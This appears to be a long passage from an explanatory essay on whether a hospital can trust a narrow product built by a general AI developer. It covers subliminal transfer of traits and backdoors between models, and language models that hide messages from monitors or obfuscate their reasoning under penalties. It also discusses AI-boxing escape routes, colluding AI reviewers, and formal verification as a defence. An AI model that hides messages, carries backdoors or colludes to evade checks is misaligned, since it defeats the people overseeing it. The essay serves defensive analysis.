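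In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts a teacher model's internal activity in a particular direction, and training a student on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift in the student. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. The same shift can have a meaningful effect on answers about animals and an arbitrary one on lists of numbers, so this account is compatible with the noise result. The two papers disagree about details, since Hadley and Gultepe could not reproduce the effect by training a single such direction on numbers from a teacher given instructions.

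Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the signal sometimes passes to a different model, which should not happen if it consists entirely of accidental features of one model. They trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted the students that gave this animal a higher probability than any control student. The table shows how often that happened and how large the increase typically was in those cases.

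| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All these counts are far above chance. Some of the strongest transfers between Pythia models came after training so long that the students had become worse at language in general. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model, which is further evidence that transfer does not require low-rank adaptation.

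Using a different base model for the student therefore seems to reduce the leak a great deal, but doesn't guarantee that nothing gets through. The risk is probably higher if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from its finished text. In that setting, Tang's team found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

### Skills, backdoors and cheating

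A fondness for owls is a simple, harmless trait, and several researchers from the original team have since tested more complicated ones. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, altered a model so that it cheated in a chess game it could not win honestly, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on numbers this model generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

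A backdoor was also transmitted through numbers. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The students, whose training data contained neither names nor French, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none of the others. In a third experiment, the teacher learned to count letters in a list of words. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at this task. The control student for the basic version of this experiment did not improve.

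For the chess result and the main backdoor result, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities. When they learned only from finished text, the backdoor needed 4.5 million lines of numbers instead of 90,000, and the final rate was 8.5%. The letter-counting skill passed through finished text, but not to a model from another company. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible and don't claim to know how often it happens in commercial training. But a company that distils its own general model has access to the probabilities, so that part of the set-up is realistic.

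Inspecting the data is unlikely to reveal a hidden trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell numbers written by a teacher model that favoured pandas from ordinary ones. Given one sample of each, it ranked them correctly 53% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The student's parameters reveal more. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) used one teacher to generate several datasets for different tasks, then fine-tuned the same base model on each separately. Because the datasets taught different skills but carried the same trait, the team looked for the parameter change that varied least across datasets, relative to its size. When they amplified this change, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions.

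This method doesn't require guessing the trait, but it always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. It also works only if the trait affects every dataset in much the same way. A method called weight lens needs just one trained student. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that it identified the trait of nearly every student they tested, including traits that never appeared in the images the researchers generated with the students' help.

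### Chips that engineers can't explain

Physical designs raise a similar suspicion, because some of the best ones look like noise. In late 2024 a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton and Uday Khankhoje at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published AI-designed parts for radio chips in *Nature Communications*. A neural network learned to predict how any pattern of metal would carry radio waves, and a search program used those predictions to find patterns that behaved as desired. The results looked like random blotches, and Sengupta said that people could not really understand them, although they could outperform conventional designs.

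A design contains a message only if its maker chose it over an equally good alternative because of the information it would convey to somebody. A design can be hard to understand, in that nobody can explain why it works, without containing a message. The blotches are strange because the search didn't favor the neat shapes that help human engineers calculate. They may still have room for a message. If a million patterns meet the specification equally well, the choice among them can carry about 20 bits, but the same is true of a million tidy designs.

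A strange design can be fairly easy to check. A passive piece of metal has no memory or transistors, so a particular date or password can't trigger it. Engineers can measure how it responds to different frequencies without understanding its shape, though it might behave unexpectedly at frequencies they don't test. But an engineer who understands every component in a digital circuit may still overlook a few that act only on a rare trigger.

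Researchers have several ways to find such hidden circuits. Agrawal and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, compared the power consumption of chips with that of chips known to be unaltered. In simulations, they detected added circuits 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. Puschner and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, compared electron-microscope images of four chips with design files that differed from the chips in 40 small ways. They found 37 of the differences, and the three they missed were all on the most modern chip.

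Both methods look for changes made during manufacturing. If the general developer puts a hidden circuit into the design, the chip will match its design. To find such circuits, Waksman and colleagues (2013) developed FANCI, a program that searches a design for connections that almost never affect the result. A year later, other researchers published hidden circuits that FANCI could not find.

### Language models that hide messages on purpose

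General models can also hide messages deliberately, although the published evidence mostly concerns older models. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski and colleagues (2025) asked several models to pass short messages through ordinary-looking text while another model checked it for anything suspicious. The models failed under normal conditions but sometimes succeeded when they had private space to work in and could agree on a code beforehand. They are now well over a year old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

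Training can also produce a code unintentionally. Skaf and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for using certain expressions in its written reasoning. The model replaced them with other expressions and kept reasoning in the same way, so the penalty only made its reasoning harder to read. The model was both the sender and the receiver of this code.

In principle, text from a language model can hide a message very well because the model computes a probability for every possible next word. Nobody knows the exact probability that a person will write a given sentence. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) proved that someone who knows the model's probabilities can hide a message with Cachin's D equal to zero. This requires special software that controls how the model chooses its words, so it is a greater worry with a dishonest company than with a model that runs on an honest company's servers.

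### Who could read the message?

A hidden message has no effect until it reaches a receiver that can recognise and act on it. In subliminal learning, the receiver is a model in training, and it needs no code because it usually shares the teacher's starting parameters. The receiver of a deliberate message must obtain the product, know or work out the code, and have a way to use what it learns.

The software that runs the scan sorter only multiplies and adds the network's parameters, so it will compute the same scores whether or not they also contain a message. The message becomes more dangerous if the supplier asks another copy of the general developer to review the sorter. That copy could recognise a code that the first copy would choose, and its review affects whether the product goes on sale. Using a different model for the review would be safer, as would keeping the sorter's files and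 outputs out of the next general model's training data. A person who obtained the files could still read the message, but only if they knew the code.

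## Can checking the product replace trust in its developer?

The hospital would not need to trust the general developer if someone else could establish that the scan sorter does its job and nothing more. Some work can be accepted from a stranger because it is easy to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where finding a solution can take many attempts but checking one is trivial. Researchers disagree about how much of an advanced AI's work people could check this way.

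### The dispute over checking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his essay "AGI Ruin" (2022) that people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good". He reasoned that the output takes effect through the real world, which people only partly understand. He also argued that an AI that solves a problem beyond human ability must have worked out something people don't know, so they can't foresee everything its plan will do.

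Yudkowsky had in mind an AI far more capable than people, with a plan big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The scan sorter is much easier to check, but his first point still applies. Its scores affect patients through radiologists, and no reviewer can tell from the code how radiologists will react to those scores.

Paul Christiano, who also worked on catching triggers while a product is in use, replied that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field. Someone who could never design a computer chip can tell whether one is good by running programs on it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI researcher John Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to this belief, which he suspects goes further than the usual slogan, "verification is easier than generation".

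Wentworth's counterexample comes from computer science. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Christiano answered that a client doesn't need one. If it isn't obvious that the program stops, the client can send it back and ask for a clearer program. Wentworth objected that a dishonest supplier would look for a program that seems obviously fine to the client but isn't.

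Christiano accepted that this could happen, but expected that somebody could then point out the trick. Security flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm once found, so other AI systems could search for them. He had looked at entries to a contest for programs with hidden bad behaviour, and thought that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone had explained them. Wentworth doubted that this was good evidence, since people would rarely notice when checking fails. He also pointed to juries, which often can't tell which lawyer has the better argument.

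Both are right, but about different claims. A single scan that the sorter gets wrong is enough to show that it has a flaw, and anybody can run that scan. Showing that it has no hidden function requires establishing a fact about every possible scan. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) similarly distinguishes tests, which show that a case exists, from proofs, which cover all cases. Christiano's argument is strong for flaws that somebody reports, but weaker for the claim that no flaws remain, which is what the hospital cares about before it buys.

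However, like Christiano's client who sends work back, the hospital can refuse products that come without evidence about all cases in a form that is easy to check, instead of having to judge whatever the developer delivers.

### An AI that may only prove theorems

Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue about how much people would have to restrict an AI's output before they could rely on that output without trusting the AI. Alice proposes tighter and tighter restrictions, and Bob looks for ways around them.

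Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that it might still acquire other aims, and that a really useful answer might be the code for a more dangerous AI. Alice puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link. Bob suggests it could influence the radio signal through the currents in its circuits. Alice runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, but Bob replies that it could manipulate whoever reads its answers. Hiding information about people from it might not help, because it could infer a lot from its own code.

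So Alice reduces each answer to a few bits. Bob points out that the time the AI takes to answer can also carry information, so Alice makes every answer take the same time. She wants to use the few bits to learn which of two policies would better protect the world from AI. Bob replies that the AI could choose the policy that helps a hostile AI later.

Finally, Alice allows only proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance, written in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A checker reads the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid or 0 if it isn't, and then thermite destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work, but he now considers the system useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. Bob answers that people in his field rarely know exactly which theorem they need, and that most of the work is thinking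 up the theorems. When Alice lets the AI propose theorems itself, Bob no longer trusts it, because its output is rich again.

Most of Alice's last design now exists, though without the thermite. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took experts months to verify. People can accept Claude's proof without reading it if they trust the checker and agree that the final theorem matches Fermat's claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

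Bob's complaint about usefulness is less serious for narrow products, because a buyer can name many properties worth proving before anyone writes code. But the buyer wants the program as well as the one bit that confirms the proof. The choices made in writing the program could carry a hidden message, and a proof that it never crashes leaves nearly all of those choices open.

### Proof-carrying code and proof-carrying output

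George Necula's proof-carrying code (1997) lets people run a program without trusting its developer. Suppose the hospital's reading list has 300 places, numbered 0 to 299, and the hospital publishes a rule that the sorter must never write outside it. The developer delivers the program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The hospital's own software derives from the program a formula that is true only if the program obeys the rule. For an instruction that writes to place i, the formula is that 0 ≤ i ≤ 299 whenever the program reaches that instruction. A small checker then confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier steps by an accepted rule of logic, and that the last step is the formula.

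The developer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the hospital only has to check it mechanically. If someone tampers with the program on its way to the hospital, the formula may change, in which case the old proof will fail. If the proof still works, the altered program also obeys the rule.

This arrangement suits language models, which sometimes make confident errors. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, says that "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects invalid proofs and makes the AI try again. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to hand-written code without one. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, argue that the checkers can provide real assurance about AI-coded systems because they are small and contain no AI.

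A proof about a program must cover everything the program will ever do, so it is often too hard to produce. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes proof-carrying output, in which an AI delivers a proof with each answer. An authority publishes a test φ that a computer can always evaluate, and an answer y to an input x complies if φ(x, y) = 1. In one of the three working examples, x is a set of signed documents, y is a tax calculation, and φ tests whether the tax follows from the documents under the published rules. The other two examples cover self-driving cars and recommendations.

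Before acting on an answer, the user also records a cryptographic commitment to the question, specification, answer, proof, checker version and time. The user can't change these afterwards and reveals the proof only in an audit. This makes clear who relied on what, which would matter if a patient sued.

Avni and colleagues exclude free-form text, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the specification. For the hospital, φ could test whether the list contains every scan exactly once, in order of score, but not whether a score of 0.02 was right for a patient, because nobody has a formula for determining whether a scan shows a bleed.

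### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Until recently, the main objection to this kind of checking was its cost. The best-known verified system is seL4, the small core of an operating system. It took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). Hardly any supplier could afford that much work for a scan sorter.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company's partner Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

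The project used existing test programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches open-source software for bugs by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs, so nobody was asked to write specifications. As Lim and colleagues explain, software combined each library with its test program and added checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. It then generated a theorem stating that the test never fails. Claude wrote a proof in the language Rocq, and Rocq's checker examined it. When Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and then had to prove the theorem for the repaired version.

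The theorems have definite limits.

| | Covered by the proofs | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Use of the library | What the 239 test programs do with it | Other ways of using it |
| Behaviour | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed check | Wrong results that no check catches |
| Machine | A mathematical model of one type of processor (RISC-V) and of Linux, running one thread at a time | Several threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, faulty hardware |

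Testing could not come close to achieving the first row, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way, including some triggered only by inputs of tens of megabytes. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines, while Keles mentions a billion. People don't need to read the proofs, which are too long for anyone to get through.

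The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates Claude's achievement. The seL4 proof showed that the system does what a detailed specification describes, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. EconoTimes also reports that Claude could not verify some programs, whose specifications Anthropic is publishing. But according to OpenNET, Claude has proved a stronger property in one case, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib follows its published standard.

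A general model that is allowed to edit a program could also make the theorem true by, for instance, removing the feature that crashes. The project penalised changes to the code, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and kept a record of every change for people to audit. People still need to judge whether the edited program is useful, because a proof that it never crashes would hold even if it did nothing.

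These proofs concern the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. If an altered compiler like Ken Thompson's had added code that could crash the program, the proof would have failed. Theorem's model covers only RISC-V processors, which are much less common than the x86 processors in most servers and many desktop computers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof of this kind for a complete x86 program under Linux.

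The table's most important row for the hospital is the one on behaviour. A proof like these would rule out a sorter that crashes when a particular mark appears in a scan, but not one that gives every scan with that mark a score of zero.

### What a proof leaves out

A valid proof can cover less than people assume. Lim and colleagues constructed a small library to illustrate this. Programs use it to open a file, read it in pieces and close it. The library should never read past the end of the file, but it compares each request with the file's total length instead of the length that remains. If a program asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file, only 24 remain for the second request, so the library reads 16 bytes past the end. The test program reads only once before closing the file, so the theorem about that program is true for every input even though the library still has the bug.

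They propose to prove theorems about test programs that can make any permitted sequence of calls, and have published such programs for 29 libraries. Proofs about these programs are harder because the prover has to consider arbitrarily long sequences and all the state the library keeps between calls.

The same thing has happened with widely used software. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protection of most Wi-Fi networks, although other researchers had proved years earlier that its method for agreeing on keys was secure. The proof was correct, but it did not cover when a device starts to use a key, and the attack made devices start using the same key twice.

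Other bugs occur outside the verified part. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers with random programs and found bugs in parts of CompCert, a verified compiler, that its proof did not cover. After about six processor-years of testing, they had found none of the wrong translations in the verified parts that they found in every other compiler they tested.

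This is good evidence that proofs work where they apply, but it is less reassuring if the developer is dishonest. A dishonest developer can read the specification to find behaviour it doesn't rule out, whereas an honest developer's mistakes fall outside the proof by chance.

The checker can also have faults. Keles writes that people discussing each new proof in Lean, another proof language, now consider whether an AI exploited a bug in the checker. Validating such proofs with a second program is becoming standard. For the 123 libraries, a reviewer has to trust Rocq's checker, the compiler that built it, the computer it runs on, and the models of the processor and of Linux.

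A model also omits physical effects. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in 2018, extract secrets from processors by measuring how long operations take. A proof that covers only the results of instructions doesn't cover timing, so it can't rule out this kind of leak. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is an extreme example, because its wiring diagram did not show how some cells affected the output.

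The hardest problem is specifying what the product should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how the head of Claude Code had Claude formalise some of Anthropic's own software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They call this a good result but say it doesn't answer the question "is this code correct?" As proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification and the assumptions becomes the main difficulty. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a related problem in testing, which is that logic bugs violate a program's implicit rules and so rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

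People can test a specification before relying on it. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod recommend writing it so that a computer can run it to check whether any observed behaviour is allowed. Theorem and Anthropic did something similar with an AI-written program that runs a subset of Python. They compared its results with those of standard Python on more than 1.7 million random programs, and 99.95% agreed. The roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases, according to OpenNET.

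Such a comparison needs a reference, and the scan sorter doesn't have a good one. Doctors can say which past scans showed a bleed, but nobody can define a bleed in terms of brightness values. Keles compares the parts of a software system to those of a car. An engine has a precise job, but there is no formula for a comfortable seat. The sorter has parts of both kinds. A proof could show that any scan waiting for four hours moves to the top of the list, whatever its score. That guarantee would limit the harm from a hidden function in the network even if nobody found it, but it would not show that the scores are accurate.

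### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend proofs from programs to their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The British research agency ARIA has funded work of this kind.

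For the scan sorter, the specification might be that no patient with a bleed waits more than an hour. The world model would have to describe how scanners produce images of the head, how bleeds look in patients of different ages, how many patients arrive and how radiologists use the list. The general developer could help write all this, but people would have to check it, since they couldn't rely on the guarantee in any situation affected by a mistake in the world model.

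Suppose the proof shows that the probability of harm is at most ε if the world model is right, and the probability that the model is wrong in some important way is δ. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the hospital can only be sure that the risk is below about 1%. A better proof would hardly change that figure, so the hospital would do better to improve the world model. But δ comes from human judgement, whereas Aguirre wants a guarantee to consist of a number and a reason to believe it.

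*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the nonprofit FAR.AI, raises two other objections. The first is that explicit software, which is the easiest thing to verify, won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using the riskier systems. The second is that an AI restricted to being a tool won't remain one, because once it is released, someone can ask it for the best next action, have a robot take that action, and repeat. The speaker still considers verification an important part of AI safety work but warns against overstating what it can do.

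The objection about tools is strongest for products with broad abilities and hardly affects a network that only scores scans. The objection about machine learning does apply to the scan sorter, since the most accurate version is probably a trained network. Researchers can already prove some things about small networks, such as that no slight change in brightness would alter a particular answer, but these proofs fall far short of showing that an answer is medically correct.

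Defenders of the programme can reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. A model that allows for more kinds of behaviour than really occur still gives a valid guarantee, although a weaker one. This approach seems most promising for products, such as a chip that multiplies numbers, that work mainly inside a computer or in a well-understood physical setting, and least promising where the harm depends on how people react to the product.

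### Building the product twice

A reviewer can sometimes avoid trusting any single developer by comparing results from several. David Wheeler used this idea to counter Ken Thompson's compiler, which inserted a backdoor into each new version of itself. Wheeler called his method diverse double-compiling and described it in full in his 2009 dissertation.

Suppose a reviewer has a compiler's source code, s, and the finished compiler, A, which supposedly came from compiling s with A itself. The reviewer first compiles s with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, X, contains different machine instructions from A because T translates programs differently. But if A matches its source code, A and X both do what s describes, so they should translate any program identically. The reviewer then compiles s with X and compares the output, Y, with A. If the two files match bit for bit, A corresponds to its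 source code. If A contains a backdoor that is missing from s, they will differ.

The unrelated compiler can have flaws and even backdoors, as long as none would affect this source code in the same way. Compiling must also give the same result every time, which requires some care because many compilers include details such as the date in their output. Wheeler applied the method successfully to GCC, a widely used compiler, and it also exposed a Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate backdoor.

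A match shows only that the finished file corresponds to the source. If the general developer put a hidden function in the scan sorter's source code, every uncompromised compiler would include it, so someone still has to read the source or prove properties of it. Wheeler's method would be more valuable for the proof checker, which is small enough for people to read, and the assurance for many products could depend on it.

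An independent company could check a neural network in a similar way, by repeating the training with the same data, code and random numbers and comparing the parameters. This would catch a trainer who had secretly changed the random numbers, as in one of the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues, but it would miss poisoned data, because both companies would use it. In practice the results often differ slightly even when everyone is honest, because chips that do many calculations at once may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

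### Comparing independent developers

Drexler expected people to have AI systems check one another. In section 20 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that people can easily keep very capable question-answering systems from colluding. Deception would require several systems to cooperate without any of them revealing it. That becomes harder when the systems differ in knowledge, abilities and tasks, when they can't remember earlier exchanges, and when some of them do well by exposing others' mistakes. People could then benefit from the systems' work without trusting any single system.

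Yudkowsky disagrees about systems far more intelligent than people. In "AGI Ruin" he argues that they could reason about each other's code and so behave "as a single agent", even if people set them against each other. A checker whose goals were quite different from the designer's might approve a dangerous design in return for a share of the result. He says this would need a kind of verifiable commitment that human-level intelligences can't make, so the argument doesn't apply to every pair of models reviewing each other's code.

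Reviewers can also fail together without colluding. Suppose five models review the sorter and each has a 10% chance of missing a given flaw. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if 2% of flaws are of a kind that all five overlook, perhaps because they were trained on the same public code, the chance is about 2%, or 2,000 times as high. Adding more reviewers of the same sort would hardly lower that chance.

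Programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people at two universities wrote the same program separately. The programs were very reliable individually, but in a million tests, two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as would be expected if their failures were independent. The programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

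General models have more in common than those programmers did. Many of the models Veracode tested leave the same types of flaw in their code, and through subliminal learning a trait can pass between models that share a starting point. Even with models from different companies, the hospital would have to measure how often their failures coincide. It could test them on programs in which people have planted flaws, but the results might not carry over to flaws a capable developer had hidden.

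### How aviation and carmakers treat their tools

Engineers in other industries have long used software tools whose mistakes could kill people. When a tool replaces part of the normal development or checking, the aviation standard DO-178C requires developers either to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for that use, or to verify its output as if a person had produced it. The requirements are stricter for a tool that can put an error into the aircraft's software than for one that can only fail to notice an error.

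ISO 26262, the standard for cars, leads to a similar result. Developers assess whether a faulty tool could introduce or overlook a dangerous error, and how likely they are to notice. If they would very probably notice, they don't have to qualify the tool.

A general model would be very hard to qualify. Users qualify a tool by stating what it should do and showing that it does this under defined conditions, and they have to reconsider the evidence whenever the tool changes. A general model can do a huge range of tasks, and its owner may replace it within months. Its behaviour can also depend on seemingly irrelevant details in its instructions, as the experiments with politically sensitive customers suggested. The practical course is to treat the model as unqualified and verify everything it produces.

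Aviation already checks the output of most compilers instead of trusting the compilers. Engineers test the compiled program against its requirements, and for the most critical software they examine any machine code they can't trace to the source. They also have to link each piece of source code to a requirement and account for code that has none. This rule targets the kind of extra behaviour that makes a hidden function possible, but a flaw in code with a legitimate purpose can still get past it.

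The standards mainly address accidents, so reviewers may not look for deliberately disguised code. The standards also rely on requirements detailed enough to compare with the code line by line. The general developer could write an ordinary program for the reading list that reviewers could check this way. But no engineer can link the scoring network's parameters to requirements, so the hospital would have to rely instead on testing the network and limiting what its scores can affect.

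## How much harm can a faulty narrow product do?

If a fault in the scan sorter gets past every test, the harm depends less on how clever the sorter is than on how many hospitals run it, what its scores affect and how soon somebody repairs it. Roughly,

harm = copies affected × harm per copy per hour × hours until repair.

If each hospital runs 300 scans a day, a fault in 200 hospitals affects 60,000 scans in one day, a number the same fault in one hospital would take 200 days to reach. A product that can plan might do more damage per hour or interfere with its own repair, but a very simple product can also do enormous harm.

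### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, the company that tested DeepSeek-R1's code, sells a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows machines a small file describing a new kind of suspicious behaviour to look for. Machines that received the file crashed. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

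Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the outage grounded flights, forced broadcasters off air and cut off customers' access to health care and banking.

The cause was an ordinary mismatch. The new file required Falcon to check 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20, so it tried to read one that didn't exist. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the test files and all the earlier updates accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon had never needed to read it. Four updates of this kind had worked without trouble that spring. In effect, Falcon contained a hidden function that nobody had planted, and the July file was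 the first to trigger it.

The file contained configuration data and no code. It did so much damage because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a crash brings down the whole computer.

Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet received it. Staff had to repair many of the others by hand, and it took ten days to get about 99% of them back online. CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it had not applied these precautions to the small files.

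### The xz Utils backdoor

The fault in the other case was deliberate. xz Utils is a free data-compression package that a great many Linux systems include. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* (Corbet, 2024) describes how several accounts, probably fake, criticised Collin in 2022 for being slow to handle other people's contributions. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had been helping him, and later became a maintainer too. Tan then added a backdoor that would have let an attacker run any program on affected machines. The effort took at least two years.

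Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered the backdoor because remote logins on his test systems were using an unusual amount of processing power. He announced it on 29 March 2024 in a message to a security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. By then the backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux and openSUSE Tumbleweed, a continuously updated version. It apparently hadn't reached the far larger number of systems that wait longer for updates, and Corbet thinks nobody had used it yet.

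In *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin, who posts as Larhzu, confirmed that two releases contained the backdoor and that Tan had created and signed both. The signatures were therefore genuine, but they established only who had made the files, not whether that person was honest.

xz only compresses data, which is about as narrow as a task can be. The backdoor was dangerous because other programs used xz, including the one that handles remote logins on some systems. The last term of the formula would also have been very different for the backdoor than for the CrowdStrike file, because a crash is obvious within minutes, while a backdoor that leaves everything working could go unnoticed for years.

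People disagree about whether the discovery shows the strength of free software, which let a curious developer investigate, or was just extraordinary luck. Corbet thinks both are true. The delay between test versions and general release also gave Freund time, although Tan had urged Linux distributors to adopt the new releases as quickly as possible.

### Ten products with a fault in common

Suppose a general model builds ten products, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault. The expected number of faulty products is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, whether or not the faults are linked. Other quantities depend heavily on how the faults are linked.

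| | One fault common to all | Independent faults |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faulty products | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is faulty | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all ten are faulty | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |

When products share a fault, failures happen less often but do much more damage. If one of a city's ten hospitals has to stop scanning, ambulances can go to the other nine, but if all ten stop, they have nowhere to go. Suppose each hospital's product has a 1% chance of failing and the damage grows with the square of the number that fail. The expected damage is then 0.01 × 10² = 1 with a shared fault, about nine times the 0.11 expected with independent faults, even though the average number of failures is the same.

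Real products fall between these extremes. Ten products from one developer have different specifications, training data and tests, so a weakness in the developer won't necessarily cause a fault in all of them. Products from ten different developers may still share faults, because they may use the same software libraries and their developers may have the same blind spots.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses a simple formula for this middle ground. If a common fault occurs with probability c, and otherwise each product fails separately with probability a, then

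P(all n fail) = c + (1 − c)aⁿ.

Suppose only a tenth of each product's 1% risk is common to all ten, so c is 0.1% and a is about 0.9%. The chance that all ten products fail is then about 0.1%, or one in 1,000. That is a tenth of the chance with a fully shared fault, but 10¹⁷ times the chance with independent faults. Adding more products cannot bring the chance below c.

### How far different models make the same errors

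No study has measured c for serious faults in released products. The best substitutes are studies of how often models give the same wrong answers or write programs that fail on the same inputs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents instead of people. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed an entry test, and the researchers then ran them on a million inputs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same set of about 1,000 items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question.

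| | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which at least two of the 48 programs failed | 115 | 429 |
| Items that all nine models misjudged | Fewer than 1 | 51 |
| How often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer | 33% | 60% |

Many of the programs in Ron's experiment had the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle around three points, but drew the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the programming language or the agent often made no difference, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

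Still, when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. This drop overstates the benefit of voting, because a single program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the original total. A majority vote easily corrects for one bad program, but it gives the wrong answer when two of the three make the same mistake.

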